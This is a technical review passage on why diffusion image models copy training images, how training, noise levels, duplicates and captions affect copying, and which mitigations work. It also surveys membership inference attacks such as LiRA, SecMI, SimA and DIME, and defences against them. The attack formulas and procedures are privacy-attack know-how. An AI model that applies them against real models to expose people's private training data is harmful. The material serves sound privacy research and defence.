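Diffusion models memorize much less when they are trained on more data. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, trained the same kind of network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and on all 50,000. The model trained on 1,000 images had a memorization rate of 92.2%, while the one trained on all 50,000 produced no copies in 256 samples. This change from copying to generating as the dataset grows is called the memorization-generalization transition.

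Larger networks need more training data to avoid memorizing. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) varied network size and the number of training records, using artificial data from eight Gaussian clusters. Copying rose with network size and fell with the number of records. One likely reason is storage. The formula for the ideal denoiser contains every training record, so a network must encode them all to reproduce that denoiser. The version of Stable Diffusion that Carlini, Hayes and colleagues attacked has fewer than six parameters per training image, far too few to store most of its training set in any detail.

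Architecture affects memorization because image networks compute each part of the output mainly from the nearby part of the input, especially when little noise remains. A purely local denoiser can match one patch to one training image and the next patch to another, and so assemble a picture that appears nowhere in the training set. Even 1,000 images contain many small patches, which makes patches much easier to learn than whole images. For idealized Gaussian images with the same statistics at every position, Dodson and colleagues prove that the influence of one pixel on the denoised value of another is at most a constant divided by the distance between them.

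A large learning rate may also prevent exact copying. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theoretical result that, at low noise levels, a large enough learning rate makes training unstable near the ideal denoiser, so the network cannot settle there.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, accept that these factors limit copying, but note that models with all of them still copy when the training set is small. They argue that the main cause of the transition is how training unfolds over time.

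### Training that stops in time

Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 face photographs from the CelebA collection, reduced to 32 × 32 grey pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured quality and copying. Two times stood out:

- **τ_gen** is when the model starts to generate good images. For a network with 4 million parameters, this took about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set.
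- **τ_mem** is when copies start to appear. It grew in proportion to the number of training images, at about 300 steps per image.

With 1,024 training images, for example, copies would appear after about 300,000 steps, and with 8,192 images, after about 2.5 million. Stopping training once image quality is good but before copying starts gives good images with almost no copies. By the same figures, a model trained on fewer than roughly 330 images would start copying before it generates good images.

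τ_mem still grew in proportion to the number of images when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that by any given step each image had been used equally often in every run. The delay therefore does not arise merely because a network with a larger training set has seen each image fewer times. They also varied the width of the network, from 1 million to 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved both times, so a larger network learned faster but also started copying sooner.

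One explanation is that the ideal denoiser has a smooth part, which would be much the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the individual photographs. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first (spectral bias), so they learn what faces have in common long before they fit particular images.

Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same pattern for a simplified two-layer network in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the second is trained. The training records are vectors of Gaussian noise. Because the network's output is linear in the trained weights, the training equations have an exact solution. The error splits into independent components, each of which shrinks exponentially at a rate set by an eigenvalue λ of a matrix, so learning that component takes time proportional to 1/λ. When the hidden units far outnumber the records, the eigenvalues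 that matter form two groups. The large ones govern what the network learns about the population and do not depend on the number of records. The small ones govern how it fits individual records, which takes time proportional to the number of records. Once the records outnumber the hidden units, the network can no longer memorize them, however long it trains.

This is the best-supported account of why a network that could memorize its data often does not, but the experiments are small. The largest network had 16 million parameters, compared with 890 million in Stable Diffusion. The face experiments also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas most diffusion models are trained with Adam, which is faster. In tests with Adam on artificial data, both times still appeared, but after far fewer steps. τ_mem also describes a training set as a whole, so it does not rule out early copying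 of a few unusual or heavily duplicated images.

### Noise levels where copying arises

A denoiser works at many noise levels, and some contribute more to copying than others. Dodson and colleagues showed this by generating samples with one of their two CIFAR-10 models at most noise levels and the other over a single range, then measuring the memorization rate. Here σ is the noise level in the convention x = y + σz.

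| Range taken from the other model | Mostly the 1,000-image model | Mostly the 50,000-image model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| High noise (σ above 8.4) | 93.0% | 0% |
| Medium noise (σ from 0.14 to 8.4) | 0% | 92.2% |
| Low noise (σ below 0.14) | 91.0% | 0% |

Whether the output was a copy depended on which model handled the medium noise levels. This is surprising because the ideal denoiser copies most strongly at low noise, where it returns the nearest training image. Dodson and colleagues tested each noise level separately by adding noise to new test images, denoising them in one step and counting how often the result was close to a single training image. The rate approached 100% for the ideal denoiser below σ = 0.3, but for the trained network it peaked at about 26% between σ = 1.1 and 5.3 and fell to almost zero at very low noise.

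A network sees only some of the possible noisy inputs during training. In high dimensions, a random noise vector almost always has nearly the same length, about σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Noisy versions of one training image therefore lie in a thin spherical shell around it. On CIFAR-10, these shells are completely separate when σ is below about 0.2, and a noisy version of a new image usually falls outside all of them. Training does not determine the network's output there, so the network extrapolates and need not return a training image.

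At high noise, the shells overlap and cover nearly all the inputs the sampler will receive, but the ideal denoiser outputs a blend of many images. Dodson and colleagues prove that this denoiser approaches a linear function that depends only on the data's mean and covariance, so a model that matches it does not reveal particular images.

Copying becomes likely at medium noise levels, where the shells still cover most inputs and a single image already dominates the weighted average. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the largest weight averages about 0.95 at σ = 2.25. Once the medium-noise steps have brought the sampler close to a training image, the low-noise steps only sharpen it. This explains why 91% of the samples still ended as copies when the low-noise denoiser was trained on all 50,000 images.

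### What the separation theorems prove

The work on training time and noise levels is mainly experimental. Ye and colleagues proved two kinds of results about the difference between the ideal denoiser and the population denoiser, which is the best denoiser for unlimited data from the same source.

Their statistical result compares training losses. Because the ideal denoiser D is a weighted average that minimizes a sum of squares, any other denoiser D′ has an extra loss of

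average of ‖D′(x; σ) − D(x; σ)‖² over noisy versions of the training records

The population denoiser thus has a higher training loss than the ideal one wherever the two differ. Ye and colleagues prove that this gap is large at low noise for data from well-separated clusters. In their scaling of the loss, the gap is at least of order d/σ² plus the variance within a cluster. The result holds unless the number of records grows exponentially with the dimension d. A somewhat larger dataset therefore does not make the population denoiser the minimizer, and a flexible network with a strong optimizer can always lower its loss by moving toward copying the training data.

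The second result, also from Ye and colleagues, concerns network size. They construct one network that approximates the ideal denoiser and another that approximates the population denoiser. The number of parameters in the first grows roughly in proportion to the number of records n, while the number in the second does not depend on n. The theorem shows that these sizes are sufficient but does not rule out a smaller network that memorizes, so it does not establish their conclusion that memorizing requires a network that grows with the data. The bound for the population denoiser also grows exponentially with the dimension d for data of fixed smoothness. For images, which have thousands of dimensions, it may be far larger than the bound for memorizing.

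Their result on steepness is a true lower bound. The sampler follows a function called the score toward likelier data. When training records are well separated, the steepest slope of the ideal denoiser's score grows like 1/σ⁴ as the noise level σ falls. For a simple population such as a Gaussian, the slope stays bounded. A network limited to gentle slopes therefore cannot reproduce the ideal denoiser at low noise. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, can impose this limit. In experiments on artificial data, moderate weight decay prevented copying and improved generalization with 3,200 records, but strong weight decay made results worse with 10,000 records, where copying was already unlikely.

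### Why models copy some images and not others

Duplicating an image in the training set raises the risk that the model memorizes it. An image that appears k times has k times the weight in the ideal denoiser's average, so it dominates that average at higher noise levels than a single copy would. This is consistent with the fact that most images extracted from Stable Diffusion were heavily duplicated.

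An image with no close neighbours can dominate for a similar reason. Dodson and colleagues prove that the weight stays concentrated on an image up to a noise level proportional to the distance to its nearest neighbour. This fits the extraction of three isolated, unduplicated images from Imagen, although the same search found none in Stable Diffusion.

Memorizing such outliers can even improve a model. Shah and colleagues adapt a theory that Feldman developed for classifiers, in which the population consists of many groups, some of them rare. Suppose a training set of n images contains one photograph of some kind of bird. If that kind makes up about one in n images of the population, fitting the photograph closely will help the model with other pictures of it. If the kind is much rarer, memorizing the photograph brings almost no benefit, but one photograph is not enough to distinguish the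 two cases. Shah and colleagues prove that the model's overall error is at least its error on unseen data plus a constant c times its error on groups with a single example. When many groups each make up about one in n images of the population, c is at least of order 1/n. Noise blurs the groups into one another, so c shrinks at high noise, and they conclude that memorization is necessary only at low noise. This is consistent with the finding that copying arises at medium noise, since a network can copy where accuracy does not require it.

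Captions also contribute to memorization, because a caption that belongs to only one training image can single out that image. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, identify a feature of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that may strengthen this effect. Its text encoder, CLIP, splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), adds an end token, and then repeats that end token until there are 77 tokens in total. CLIP's training optimizes only the first end token's vector to summarize the whole prompt, but the repeats produce similar vectors, so the image model receives many near-copies of the summary. Every memorized prompt in earlier reports has fewer than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 places for these near-copies.

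Kim and No tested this on 458 prompts that reliably trigger copies. Removing the padding vectors made the output almost unrelated to the original copy, with an average SSCD similarity of 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.95 when they removed only the main end vector and 0.42 when they removed the vectors for the words. The padding thus carries more of the signal that triggers a copy than the words do.

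### Removing duplicates

The most direct remedy is to remove duplicates before training. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, retrained their models and repeated their extraction experiment. The number of different training images they extracted fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986, so duplicates explain only part of the copying on that dataset. Removing duplicates should reduce image quality only slightly, since one copy of each image stays in the data.

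Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data had duplicates removed, produced far fewer exact copies in Webster's tests than version 1. Kim and No dispute that deduplication was the main reason. Version 2.1 uses a different text encoder that no longer fills short prompts with the end token, and they credit this change for the near absence of exact copies. The training data and the text encoder both changed between versions 1.4 and 2.1, and Kim and No did not train a model with only one of the changes, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Template copies remain in version 2, since a search for near-identical images can miss them.

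### Changing the training

Shah and colleagues reduce copying by limiting how much the network trains on clean images. Their method builds on Ambient Diffusion, a technique for learning from corrupted images. Before training, they choose a noise level σₙ and make a single noisy copy yₙ of each training image at that level. The network then trains on the clean images at noise levels below σₙ, and only on the noisy copies, with more noise added, at levels above it.

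The network can still learn to predict clean images from these copies. In the convention x = y + σz, the best guess of the noisy copy is a fixed mixture of the best guess of the clean image and the current input x. The loss above σₙ is therefore

‖(1 − r) · D(x; σ) + r · x − yₙ‖², with r = σₙ²/σ²

If the network memorizes, it memorizes the noisy copies. Each image must have only one noisy copy, because anyone who had many could average them and cancel the noise. The next table compares this method with ordinary training. "Copies" is the share of generated images above a strict similarity threshold, which Shah and colleagues set separately for each dataset. A lower FID means better images.

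| Training set | Copies, ordinary | Copies, Ambient | FID, ordinary | FID, Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 300 images | 56.6% | 9.6% | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 43.4% | 26.3% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 3,000 images | 0.08% | 0.06% | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| FFHQ faces, 300 images | 47.9% | 29.9% | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| FFHQ faces, 1,000 images | 33.9% | 7.5% | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| FFHQ faces, 3,000 images | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.4 | 6.5 |

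Copying fell with almost no loss of quality, but the benefit nearly disappeared at 3,000 images, where ordinary training already produced few exact copies. Using noisy data at every noise level would reduce copying further, to 10.6% for 300 faces, but would raise the FID to 27.9 because the model never learns fine detail. The method also does little to reduce copying triggered by captions. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, the average similarity to the nearest training image fell only from 0.378 to 0.373. They state that the method gives no privacy guarantee, and below σₙ the network still learns directly from the clean images.

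Dodson and colleagues target the medium noise levels more directly by leaving them out of training. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 car images, skipping σ from 1 to 5 reduced the memorization rate from 78.8% to 0.7% and improved the FID from 3.72 to 2.35. On 1,024 grayscale CelebA faces, skipping the widest range they tried reduced the rate from 75% to 9%, but they found a trade-off between copying and image quality on this dataset. They have not tested the method on a large text-to-image model.

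Ye and colleagues instead removed the 20% of a trained network's attention heads (units that combine information from different parts of the input) that contributed least at low noise, then trained the network further. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the memorization rate fell from 73.8% to 68.6%, and the FID improved slightly, from 15.5 to 15.1. Removing heads at random lowered the memorization rate a little more, to 66.9%, but worsened the FID to 17.1. Selecting heads by their contribution therefore protected image quality but didn't reduce memorization more than random removal did.

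### Changing prompts and attention during generation

Most people who use a large model cannot retrain it, so many recent methods act only while it generates images. Kim and No replace the padding token in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an exclamation mark and remove the end vector. On prompts that trigger copies, this reduced the average SSCD score against the original output to 0.08. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. The change needs no extra computation and no detection of risky prompts.

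Other methods change cross-attention, the part of the network that determines how strongly each token influences each region of the image. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) spreads attention more evenly over neighbouring tokens in the first few steps. Throughout generation, it also doubles the weight of the prompt's words and cuts the weight of the padding to a tenth. Reweighting the tokens accounts for nearly all the reduction in similarity, which agrees with Kim and No's finding about padding. Spreading attention mainly restores some of the image's lost match with the prompt.

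Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, change both attention and guidance. With ordinary guidance, the model makes one noise prediction f₀ with an empty prompt and another, f₋, with the user's prompt, then exaggerates the difference between them. Zhao and colleagues add a third prediction, f₊, for which they weaken the attention to any token that receives an unusually large share. Their method, GUARD, uses

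f₀ + s · (f₊ − f₀) − r · (f₋ − f₀)

where s sets the pull toward the modified prediction and r the push away from the original one.

In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) score each cross-attention head by how much its attention changes when they replace the prompt with an empty one. Prompts that trigger copies produce a few very high scores in the first four of Stable Diffusion's 16 cross-attention layers. In each of these four layers, the method takes the three or four highest-scoring heads and subtracts the part of their output that lies in the direction of the change the prompt causes.

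The table shows the average SSCD similarity to the training image and the CLIP score, before and after each method.

| Method | Model and prompts | Similarity to training image | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, mixed | 0.547 → 0.209 | 0.303 → 0.269 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, exact copies | 0.875 → 0.079 | 0.346 → 0.266 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, template copies | 0.776 → 0.517 | 0.219 → 0.186 |
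| Zhao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2, template copies | 0.735 → 0.193 | 0.215 → 0.183 |
| Lian and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, mixed | 0.512 → 0.158 | 0.301 → 0.259 |
| Lian and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2, mixed | 0.631 → 0.266 | 0.295 → 0.273 |

The starting values differ partly because Zhao and colleagues kept only prompts with a similarity above 0.7. All three methods greatly reduce similarity on average, but template copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are much harder to suppress than exact ones. Individual prompts can also still produce copies even when the average similarity is low.

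All the methods make images match their prompts less well, although some loss is expected because a copied training image usually fits its own caption well. Joo and colleagues also measured ImageReward, a score that predicts human preferences, and it fell from 0.06 to −0.26. Intervening only when a detector flags a prompt can limit these losses. With a detector that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, their method reduced similarity on memorized prompts from 0.549 to 0.348, compared with 0.208 when they applied it to every prompt.

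Lian and colleagues' results also weaken the claim in their title. When they left the first four layers unchanged and suppressed heads in the other twelve, similarity still fell from 0.512 to 0.218, although the CLIP score dropped to 0.193. The first four layers are the most efficient place to intervene, but the signals that lead to copying also pass through other layers.

### Whether copies can still be recovered

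Methods that act during generation leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has downloaded the model can switch the methods off and generate the copies again. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that memorized information may remain in the weights and aim only to keep it out of the images. Such methods can therefore protect a hosted service but not a released model. Even for a service, the evaluations mostly use prompts already known to trigger copies, whereas an attacker could search for new prompts that produce copies despite the defence.

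Editing the weights may not remove a memorized image either. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2025) tested methods that prune the weights thought to be responsible for particular copies, and found that small changes to the prompt's embedding made the pruned models produce the copies again. Further training does not reliably remove memorized images, since Openjourney and Realistic Vision still produced copies after it.

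Stopping training early, training on noisy data and skipping noise levels are more promising because they aim to prevent memorization in the first place. However, the experiments on these methods counted copies of training data only in ordinary samples. A determined attacker can find more, as Mei and colleagues did by steering the sampler.

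## How membership inference works on diffusion models

An attacker can infer that a photograph was in a diffusion model's training set even if the model never generates a copy of it. Training lowers the denoising error on the training records, so the denoiser usually predicts the noise in them slightly more accurately than the noise in new records from the same source. Membership attacks measure this difference.

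Nearly all membership inference attacks on diffusion models compare a score for the candidate record with a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker computes the same score for records known not to be in the training set. A threshold that only 1% of those records pass gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. Most published results come from small models trained for many passes over their data, which makes members easier to detect.

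### The denoising loss

The simplest score is the training loss on the candidate x, at one step t and for one draw of noise z:

score(x) = ‖z − f(√ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z, t)‖²

A low score suggests that the record was in the training set. An image classifier has one loss per record, but a diffusion model's loss varies with the step t and the draw of z, so the attacker has to choose which t and z to use.

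Nasr and colleagues, who extracted images from Stable Diffusion, searched for the diffusion step where membership inference works best on CIFAR-10. They trained 16 class-conditional models, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images, and computed the loss of every image under every model at each of 1,000 steps. Attacks worked best between steps 50 and 300. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, these steps correspond to noise levels σ from about 0.17 to 1.2, within the medium range where Dodson and colleagues found that copying arises.

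Predicting the noise in an image is easier when there is a lot of it than when there is little, since an input that is nearly pure noise is already a close estimate of that noise. Nasr and colleagues conjecture the opposite, that the task is easy for any image with little noise and too hard for any image with a lot. But they are probably right that single images matter little at either extreme, which agrees with Dodson and colleagues' results on copying.

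### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio attack

The loss depends on how difficult an image is as well as on whether the model trained on it. A photo of a plain blue sky has a low loss under almost any model, while a photo of a cluttered street may have a high loss even under a model that trained on it. An attack that uses one threshold for all images therefore tends to flag easy images as members and miss difficult images that are members.

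The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed for classifiers, corrects for this with shadow models. The attacker trains many models on random subsets of similar data, so that some train on the candidate and others don't. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the candidate's losses under the models that trained on it and another to its losses under the rest, computes the candidate's loss under the target model, and checks which distribution makes that loss more likely. A loss of 0.030 would be strong evidence of membership if models not trained on the image typically gave 0.040, but no evidence if they also gave 0.030.

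Nasr and colleagues identified 71% of members at a 1% false-positive rate by measuring the loss at step 100. The best attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers identified fewer than 20%, though part of the gap may be because diffusion models usually train for much longer. The loss varies erratically from one draw of noise to the next. Averaging it over 20 draws, and over the image and its mirror image, raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 44% at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

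The easiest members to detect looked very unlike the rest of CIFAR-10, while the hardest images all had exact duplicates in the dataset. Membership is ambiguous for these duplicated images, because the model may have trained on the duplicate even when the candidate was left out.

Nasr and colleagues also attacked models at different points in training. As the FID improved, the true-positive rate at 1% FPR rose from 7% to nearly 100%. They conclude that better models may leak more. However, the model also sees each image more often as training continues, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of better image quality from that of repeated exposure.

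The main obstacle to LiRA is the compute it needs, because each shadow model takes about as long to train as the target. The attacker also needs to know how the developer trained the target.

### Scores that avoid random noise

Several attacks reduce the variation from random noise without averaging over many draws. SecMI, from Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, uses a sampling rule that adds no fresh noise and works in both directions. From a noisy image xₜ, it first estimates the clean image,

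x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · f(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

and then mixes this estimate with the same noise prediction in the proportions for a neighbouring step s:

xₛ = √ᾱₛ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₛ) · f(xₜ, t)

The attacker starts from the clean candidate and moves it up to noise step 100 in ten jumps. The attacker then moves it one step further up and back down, and uses the squared distance between the start and end of this round trip as the score. The round trip would return exactly to its starting point if the denoiser predicted the same noise at both noise levels, so the score measures how much the prediction changes between neighbouring levels. It tends to be smaller for members.

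SecMI needs 12 queries. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 88%, but it found only 9.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Duan and colleagues raised the share of members found to 38.0% by training a classifier on the pixel-by-pixel errors, but the classifier needed 5,000 known members and 5,000 known non-members for training.

PIA, an attack by Kong and colleagues, needs two queries. The attacker first submits the clean candidate x at step 0 and gets the prediction z₀ = f(x, 0). The attacker then mixes z₀ into x in place of random noise and queries the denoiser at step t. The score is the size of the difference between the two predictions.

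Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, reduce the attack to one query. Their method, SimA, submits the clean candidate as if it were a noisy image from step t and measures the size of the predicted noise,

score(x) = ‖f(x, t)‖

The attack computes the denoising loss with the random noise set to zero, which leaves only the size of the model's noise prediction. This works because, for an ideal denoiser, that size is proportional to the distance between the input and a weighted average of the training records. At low noise, the distance is close to zero for a member but larger for a non-member, whose average lies on other records. Rao and colleagues measure size by the fourth powers of the prediction's entries instead of their squares because this worked slightly better, though they have no firm explanation.

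Li, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection*, keep the random noise but make it much weaker. They score each image by the average distance between five noise predictions at successive steps, which should be smaller for members. On CIFAR-10, reducing the noise to a tenth of its usual strength raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 4% to about 30%. The method's advantage over SecMI nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, where it found 9.7% of members and SecMI found 9.3%.

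### A separate threshold for each image

LiRA corrects for an image's difficulty by training more diffusion models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses much smaller networks instead. The method computes SecMI's score for images outside the training data, then trains a small network on those scores to predict an image's 1% quantile, the value that only 1% of similar non-members would fall below. The attack classifies a candidate as a member if its score is lower than this prediction.

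Quantile regression learns such a threshold by penalizing errors unevenly. For the 1% quantile, it penalizes a prediction that is too high 99 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the network learns a value that few scores fall below. Tang and colleagues trained seven networks of 5,666 parameters each on random resamples of the data and took a majority vote. They estimate that preparing the attack takes 36 minutes on one processor, compared with 12 days for an attack that trains six shadow models.

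On CIFAR-10, the attack found 99.9% of members at 1% FPR, whereas the same score with one shared threshold found 9.6%. At 0.1% FPR, the figures were 99.9% and 0.7%. No other attack covered here that works from denoiser queries comes close on the same public model. A white-box attack by Pang and colleagues, which uses gradients and shadow models, reached 99.7% at 1% FPR, so the model may well contain enough information. It is less clear how such small networks could predict thresholds this precisely from the image alone. The attack also meets its target false-positive rate only if the predicted quantiles are accurate for new images. The result needs independent confirmation, and the later comparisons by Rao and colleagues and by Do and Alabi did not include the method.

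### Bias, crowding and DIME

A non-member can also produce a small noise prediction if it lies in the middle of several training records, because their weighted average can fall almost exactly on it. Rao and colleagues recognized this possibility but expected it to be rare, because the average of several images seldom looks like a real image. Do and Alabi built their attack, DIME (denoiser ideal membership error), to catch these cases.

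Their derivation starts from the ideal denoiser and its weights wᵢ, and is simplest in the convention x = y + σz. Suppose the attacker submits the candidate c itself at noise level σ. Do and Alabi define the estimation error as the average squared distance from the candidate to a training record drawn with probabilities wᵢ:

M = Σ wᵢ · ‖yᵢ − c‖²

Let m be the weighted average Σ wᵢ yᵢ, which is also the denoiser's output at c. Now write yᵢ − c as (yᵢ − m) + (m − c) and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because the weighted deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves

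M = ‖m − c‖² + Σ wᵢ · ‖yᵢ − m‖²

The split is exact. The term ‖m − c‖² is the bias, the squared distance between the candidate and the denoiser's output. The predicted noise is (c − m)/σ, so SimA measures only the bias. The other term, which Do and Alabi call crowding, measures how widely the plausible source records spread around their average. Both terms are small for an isolated member at low noise.

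In a training set of −1 and +1, both records are equally far from the non-member candidate 0, so each has a weight of one half at every noise level. Their average is 0, so the bias is zero, the most member-like value possible. But both records are at distance 1 from the average, so the crowding is 1 and M is 1.

At noise level 1, the member +1 has weights of 0.88 on itself and 0.12 on −1. The weighted average is 0.76, the bias is 0.06 and the crowding is 0.42, so M is 0.48. An attack based on bias alone would rank the non-member 0 as more likely to be a member than +1, while an attack based on the full estimation error would rank them correctly.

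An attacker who doesn't know the training records cannot compute the crowding directly, but the crowding also determines how quickly the denoiser's output changes when its input moves. Near an isolated record, the output stays almost fixed on that record. Between several records, a small shift in the input changes their weights and moves the output. For the ideal denoiser, the crowding equals σ² times the sum of the output's slopes, one for each input coordinate. In the two-point example at noise level 1, the output is tanh(x), whose slope is 1 at 0 and 0.42 at +1. These slopes match the two crowding values above.

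DIME estimates both terms by querying the denoiser once at the candidate and then at one or more copies with every pixel shifted slightly up or down at random. The average size of the predictions at the shifted copies estimates the bias. The change in the predictions along the direction of each shift estimates the sum of the slopes. The score is a weighted sum of the two estimates, with the weights, noise level and shift size fitted on calibration data.

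The attack needs gray-box access and data from the same population. In Do and Alabi's setup, the attacker can also calibrate on records already known to be members. Their experiments used half of the labelled members for this, which is more than an outsider would usually know.

### How the scores compare

Do and Alabi reran the earlier attacks on the same public CIFAR-10 model that Rao and colleagues used, with the same split into members and non-members. The table shows both sets of results. "SimA, averaged" makes 30 queries with random noise and takes the mean size of the predictions.

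| Attack | Queries | AUC, Do and Alabi | TPR at 1% FPR, Do and Alabi | AUC, Rao and colleagues | TPR at 1% FPR, Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 84.4% | 6.6% | 84.7% | 24.1% |
| PIA | 2 | 88.6% | 14.2% | 91.9% | 29.5% |
| SecMI | 12 | 88.5% | 10.5% | 89.7% | 33.4% |
| SimA | 1 | 90.4% | 14.1% | 90.5% | 35.9% |
| SimA, averaged | 30 | 92.0% | 16.1% | – | – |
| DIME | 2 | 91.5% | 30.9% | – | – |
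| DIME | 31 | 93.9% | 50.8% | – | – |

In Do and Alabi's tests, DIME found 50.8% of members at 1% FPR, against 16.1% for averaged SimA with almost the same number of queries. Their results mostly agree with Rao and colleagues' on AUC but differ by a factor of two to four on the true-positive rate at 1% FPR. Rao and colleagues tried steps 0 to 300 and reported the best result, while Do and Alabi chose their settings on one half of the data and measured performance on the other. Do and Alabi's stricter procedure should give lower figures, though it may not explain the whole gap. Duan and colleagues' own figure for SecMI, 9.1%, is close to Do and Alabi's.

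The discrepancy matters more on other datasets. On ImageNet, Do and Alabi attacked Guided Diffusion, a public pixel-space model that generates 256 × 256-pixel images. DIME found 14.3% of members with two queries, while the best earlier attack in their tests found 9.3% with ten. But Rao and colleagues had reported 21.7% for SimA and 34.7% for SecMI on the same type of model. On CIFAR-100, they reported 38.8% for SimA, which also exceeds DIME's best result of 26.9%. DIME has the highest AUC on both datasets, but it is unclear which attack is best at low false-positive rates.

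If a model matched the ideal denoiser, the membership signal would be strongest at the lowest noise levels. Do and Alabi found this pattern on the ImageNet model, which has about 550 million parameters, but not on their models of about 35 million. They suggest that larger networks come closer to the ideal denoiser, whose output changes abruptly between neighbouring training records when there is little noise. The models also differ in data and training, so size may not be the only reason.

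### Attacks that use only generated images

The attacks above need access to the denoiser, which commercial image services rarely offer. Attackers who see only finished images have much less information. Many attacks on GANs assume that generated images lie closer to members than to non-members. Duan and colleagues tried three of these attacks on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model and got accuracies between 50.5% and 53.2%, barely better than guessing. The generated images as a whole were almost equally close to both groups, with an FID of 9.66 against the members and 9.85 against the non-members.

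*Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who can also choose the initial noise does much better against fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack exploits a flaw in Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, which leaves the original image at about 7% of its strength at the last step of the forward process. The model can therefore learn during training to use faint traces of an image in what should be pure noise.

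The attacker runs the deterministic sampler of the public, original Stable Diffusion backwards from the candidate image to obtain matching initial noise. The attacker then gives this noise and the image's caption to the fine-tuned model and measures how close the generated image is to the candidate. A model fine-tuned on that image tends to reconstruct it more closely.

Lian and colleagues tested four datasets, with between 416 and 2,500 members each. The average AUC was 84.6%, and the attack found 18.4% of members at 1% FPR. The best earlier attack that used only generated images reached 70.3% and 11.1%, even though it required shadow models and a trained classifier. The attack by Lian and colleagues depended heavily on the initial noise, and replacing it with random noise reduced the AUC from 90.5% to 62.2% on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

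The attack also depends on the caption. With captions from an automatic captioning model instead of the real ones, the AUC on MS-COCO fell to 63.5% and the true-positive rate to 5.6%. The attacker must be able to supply the initial noise. Open-source software allows this, but a service that accepts only a prompt would block the attack.

### Latent and pixel models

Latent diffusion models appear to leak less than models that work on pixels. Rao and colleagues attacked Guided Diffusion and a latent model trained on ImageNet, using the same 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members for both.

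| Attack | AUC, pixel model | AUC, latent model | TPR at 1% FPR, pixel model | TPR at 1% FPR, latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 60.4% | 47.9% | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| PIA | 66.4% | 56.8% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| SecMI | 82.6% | 56.9% | 34.7% | 2.3% |
| SimA | 89.8% | 56.1% | 21.7% | 2.0% |

Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoder that compresses each image, because it discards fine detail that might identify an individual training image. But the two models also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of compression.

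A controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 gives better evidence. Rao and colleagues trained encoders with different strengths of regularization, which limits how much information the compressed image can carry, and then trained a latent diffusion model on each. A little regularization made the attack more accurate, but increasing it further steadily reduced the attack's AUC. Image quality suffered only at the highest settings. Training the encoder with a discriminator, as in a GAN, reduced leakage and improved image quality.

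A latent model that trains for a long time on little data is vulnerable to membership inference despite its compression. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a few thousand MS-COCO photographs for 150,000 steps. SecMI then reached an AUC of 87.5% and found 14.0% of members at a 1% false positive rate. For hospitals or artists who fine-tune a public model on a small private collection, this result is more relevant than the low figures on ImageNet.

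### Defences against membership tests

Differentially private training reduced even DIME's performance to near chance, but it adds noise that can spoil image quality, so researchers have looked for defences that harm quality less. The simplest is to vary the training images. When Duan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models without the usual random mirroring, SecMI's accuracy and AUC were both above 90%, compared with 81% and 88% with mirroring. Stronger distortions prevented the model from learning to generate usable images.

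*Dual-Model Defense* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) splits the training set into two halves and trains a separate model on each. In DualMD, one of its two methods, the models take turns at the denoising steps, so a model that never saw a given training record handles half of the steps. DualMD is meant for services that release only images, since anyone with the weights could attack each model separately.

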